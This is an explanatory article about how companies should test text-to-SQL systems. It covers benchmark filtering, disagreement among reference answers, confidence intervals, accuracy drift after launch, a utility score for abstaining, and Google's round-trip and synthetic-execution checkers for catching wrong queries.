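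Filtering the questions can make a test easier than real use. Brown's team started with 501 candidate questions from the log of ClickHouse's internal assistant and kept 201. It dropped questions that made sense only as part of a conversation and those that its copy of the database couldn't answer. It also dropped 39 because three models had given three different answers, and those were probably among the hardest or least clear. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 154 of the 201 correctly, or 76.6%. If it had also been tested on the 39 and failed them all, it would have scored 64%.

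People also need to check the answers. Brown's team accepted an answer as correct if at least two of the three models agreed on it. All three agreed on only 51.7% of the questions, and Brown concedes that nobody knows how often the models agree on a wrong answer. Having a model review an existing answer key is not enough either. When Zhu and colleagues had a model audit BIRD's training questions, 90.6% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only 24.5% of the errors human experts flagged.

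Experts disagree as well. Three of them judged the answers to Merkle's 150 queries and were split on 27 (18%). A test should therefore accept several answers where a question allows them, and tolerate differences in form. At ClickHouse, 84.9% of the scored result tables matched the reference only after a program had matched up the corresponding columns, such as `total_dollar_usage` and `monthly_spend`. Serrao and colleagues used a language model to match the columns and an ordinary program to compare the values. Averaged over right and wrong answers, this method agreed with the experts 87.3% of the time.

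A company should test the system with the permissions and documents it will have in use. *GROUND* notes that Spider and BIRD don't score whether a query uses an approved metric, applies a required filter or respects row-level security (rules about which rows each user may see). Suppose the shop opens a second branch, and managers may see only their own branch's customers. The correct count of last quarter's active customers might then be 1 for one manager and 2 for the owner. If the system also gave the manager 2, a test run from an administrator's account would miss the error. The test documents should include outdated ones, because the system will find those in use too.

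The test also has to be large enough. Sikaria's best set-up answered 89 of 107 questions correctly, or 83.2%. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's formula) for the true accuracy is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is 0.832, n is 107 and z is 1.96, which gives 0.820 ± 0.071, or about 75% to 89%. Between one answer in nine and one in four is therefore probably wrong. To measure an accuracy of 85% to within three points either way, a company would need about 540 questions. At Uber's estimate of ten minutes per query, writing the reference answers would take 90 hours, not including time to check them.

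Smaller tests can still be useful for finding gaps. Anthropic found that more than a few dozen questions per topic added little. It doesn't let the owners of a business area announce the agent to their colleagues until the agent passes a threshold, initially about 90%. A score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79% to 96%. Anthropic takes a good score as a sign that there are no obvious gaps, and separately tracks how well test scores predict accuracy in live use.

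Accuracy can also fall after a system passes a test. Anthropic's agent scored about 95% on the company's tests at launch but about 65% within a month, because the company's data changed daily while the agent's instructions stayed the same. The team now keeps the instructions in the same repository as the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also update the instructions.

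### Drafts for analysts, answers for everyone else

The accuracy a company should demand depends on who receives the output. An analyst who gets a draft query can read it, fix it or throw it away. A manager who gets only a number has to trust it. Alrashed and colleagues use a score that makes the difference explicit:

$$U = \frac{\text{right answers} - X \cdot \text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

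X is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the value of a right one, and declining to answer scores zero. Answering is better than declining only if the error rate is below 1/(1 + X). The table applies this to three uses, with invented values of X for the manager and the finance report.

| Use | X | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draft query for an analyst | 0.7 | 58% |
| Rough figure for a manager | 3 | 25% |
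| Figure in a finance report | 20 | 5% |

The analyst's X is based on the assumptions that a good draft saves seven minutes, as Uber estimates, and that a bad one wastes five. If so, LinkedIn's chatbot, with about half its answers correct or close to it, is worth having for people who read SQL, though the same accuracy would be unacceptable for a finance report. The calculation holds only if analysts notice the bad drafts, so a test for this use should measure how long they take to reach a correct query and how many errors they miss. For people who can't read SQL, the test should measure the share of answers that look right but are wrong.

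A company can apply different rules to different uses. Anthropic requires a person to sign off on anything that goes to its leadership. All other answers carry a note on the type of source, how fresh the data is and who owns it. Anthropic's team still has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible.

### Google's two ways of checking a query

Alrashed and colleagues at Google tested whether a program can catch such errors before the user sees them. In live use there is no gold query to compare with, so their checkers receive only the question, the schema and the generated SQL. They aren't given the system's reasoning, which makes them less likely to repeat it.

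Suppose the shop owner asks who has spent more than 50 in total, and the system looks for single orders above 50. The two methods would work like this:

- **Round-trip critique.** One model, which hasn't seen the question, translates the SQL back into ordinary language: "Which customers placed an order worth more than 50?" Another model compares this with the owner's question on a scale from 1 to 5. The checker rejects the query if the score is below 4.
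- **Synthetic execution.** A model invents a tiny database and works out the right answer for it. The database might contain a customer with two orders of 30, who belongs on the list. The checker runs the query on this data and rejects it because the customer is missing.

The team compared both with the usual method, in which a model simply judges whether the SQL answers the question. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro and queries that a Google system had written for Spider, BIRD and the smaller KaggleDBQA. That system was right on 73.0% of the questions when it answered all of them. These are the results in per cent, with execution accuracy as the measure of what was right:

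| Checker | Wrong queries caught | Right queries rejected | Questions answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 73.0 |
| Direct judgement | 22.5 | 6.2 | 89.5 | 76.4 |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2 | 15.8 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5 | 16.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| All three must accept | 63.6 | 32.6 | 59.2 | 83.1 |

The rejection rates include the benchmarks' gold queries, so they don't correspond exactly to the last two columns. The study's headline figure of 64% comes from the strictest combination, in which any one checker can block an answer. That combination also blocks a third of the right answers and takes over 90 seconds. The checkers most often missed queries that returned the wrong columns or loosened a filter, such as by replacing "and" with "or".

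### False alarms that were real errors

Synthetic execution rejected 1,067 of the benchmarks' own gold queries, and many of the rejections were justified. The team examined 90 of them by hand and found that in 63 cases the query was wrong or the question was unclear. One question in KaggleDBQA asks how many acres burned in North Carolina, but its gold query filters for New York. Another, in BIRD, asks for the number of cities in a county, and its gold query counts rows. That gives the right answer for the county in the question, but for another county it would return 36 cities instead of 16.

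Alrashed and colleagues attribute over two-thirds of the system's apparent failures to faulty labels. Their sample supports a narrower claim, because it consists of gold queries that the checker rejected, not a random selection of the system's failures. They also drew 15 queries from each of six groups of very different sizes. Weighting the groups by size gives an estimate of about 674 faulty queries out of 1,067, or 63%. This still agrees with other teams' audits of BIRD.

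Accounting for the faulty labels also improves the estimated accuracy of synthetic execution. The team estimates that it wrongly rejects only about 4% of correct queries and catches about 59% of wrong ones. The team did not publish corrected figures for the three checkers combined.

### Answering less often

It is useful for a company to know how many wrong answers a checker stops and how many right ones it holds back. At 85% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield 150 wrong answers. A checker that catches 64% of them stops 96 and lets 54 reach users unflagged. At the measured rate of false alarms, it also holds back 277 of the 850 right answers. Users would receive 627 answers, 8.6% of them wrong, and the other 373 questions would go to an analyst.

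At the corrected rates, synthetic execution alone would let through 62 wrong answers but hold back only 36 right ones. That looks like the better trade-off for most uses, though these rates are estimates from a small sample.

Whether it is worth abstaining so often depends on X, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. In Google's test, the strictest combination scores higher than having no checker when X is above 1.4. At X = 10, which Alrashed and colleagues give as an example of high stakes, every version they tested scores below zero, so a system that never answered would do better. They recommend publishing the share of questions answered and the accuracy of the answers separately, so that each company can weigh them for its own use.

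When a system declines to answer, it also needs to explain why, or the user won't know whether to rephrase the question or ask an analyst. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and Panda, 2026) describes a small model that judges a query from 67 features, such as how ambiguous the question is and whether the query fits the schema. Because the features are explicit, the system can show which of them counted against a query.

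These rates come from public benchmarks, and checkers may do worse on company questions that depend on unwritten rules. If the shop's system counts logins instead of orders, translating its SQL back into a question gives "How many customers logged in last quarter?" A checker that doesn't know the shop's definition of "active" could easily accept that question. Giving the checker the same definitions as the system would help only where someone has written them down.

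Even at Google's measured rates, a checker can't make up for a weak system. A company that tolerates 5% wrong answers in a finance report would need a system that is right about 91% of the time before the strictest check, and about a third of the questions would still go unanswered.
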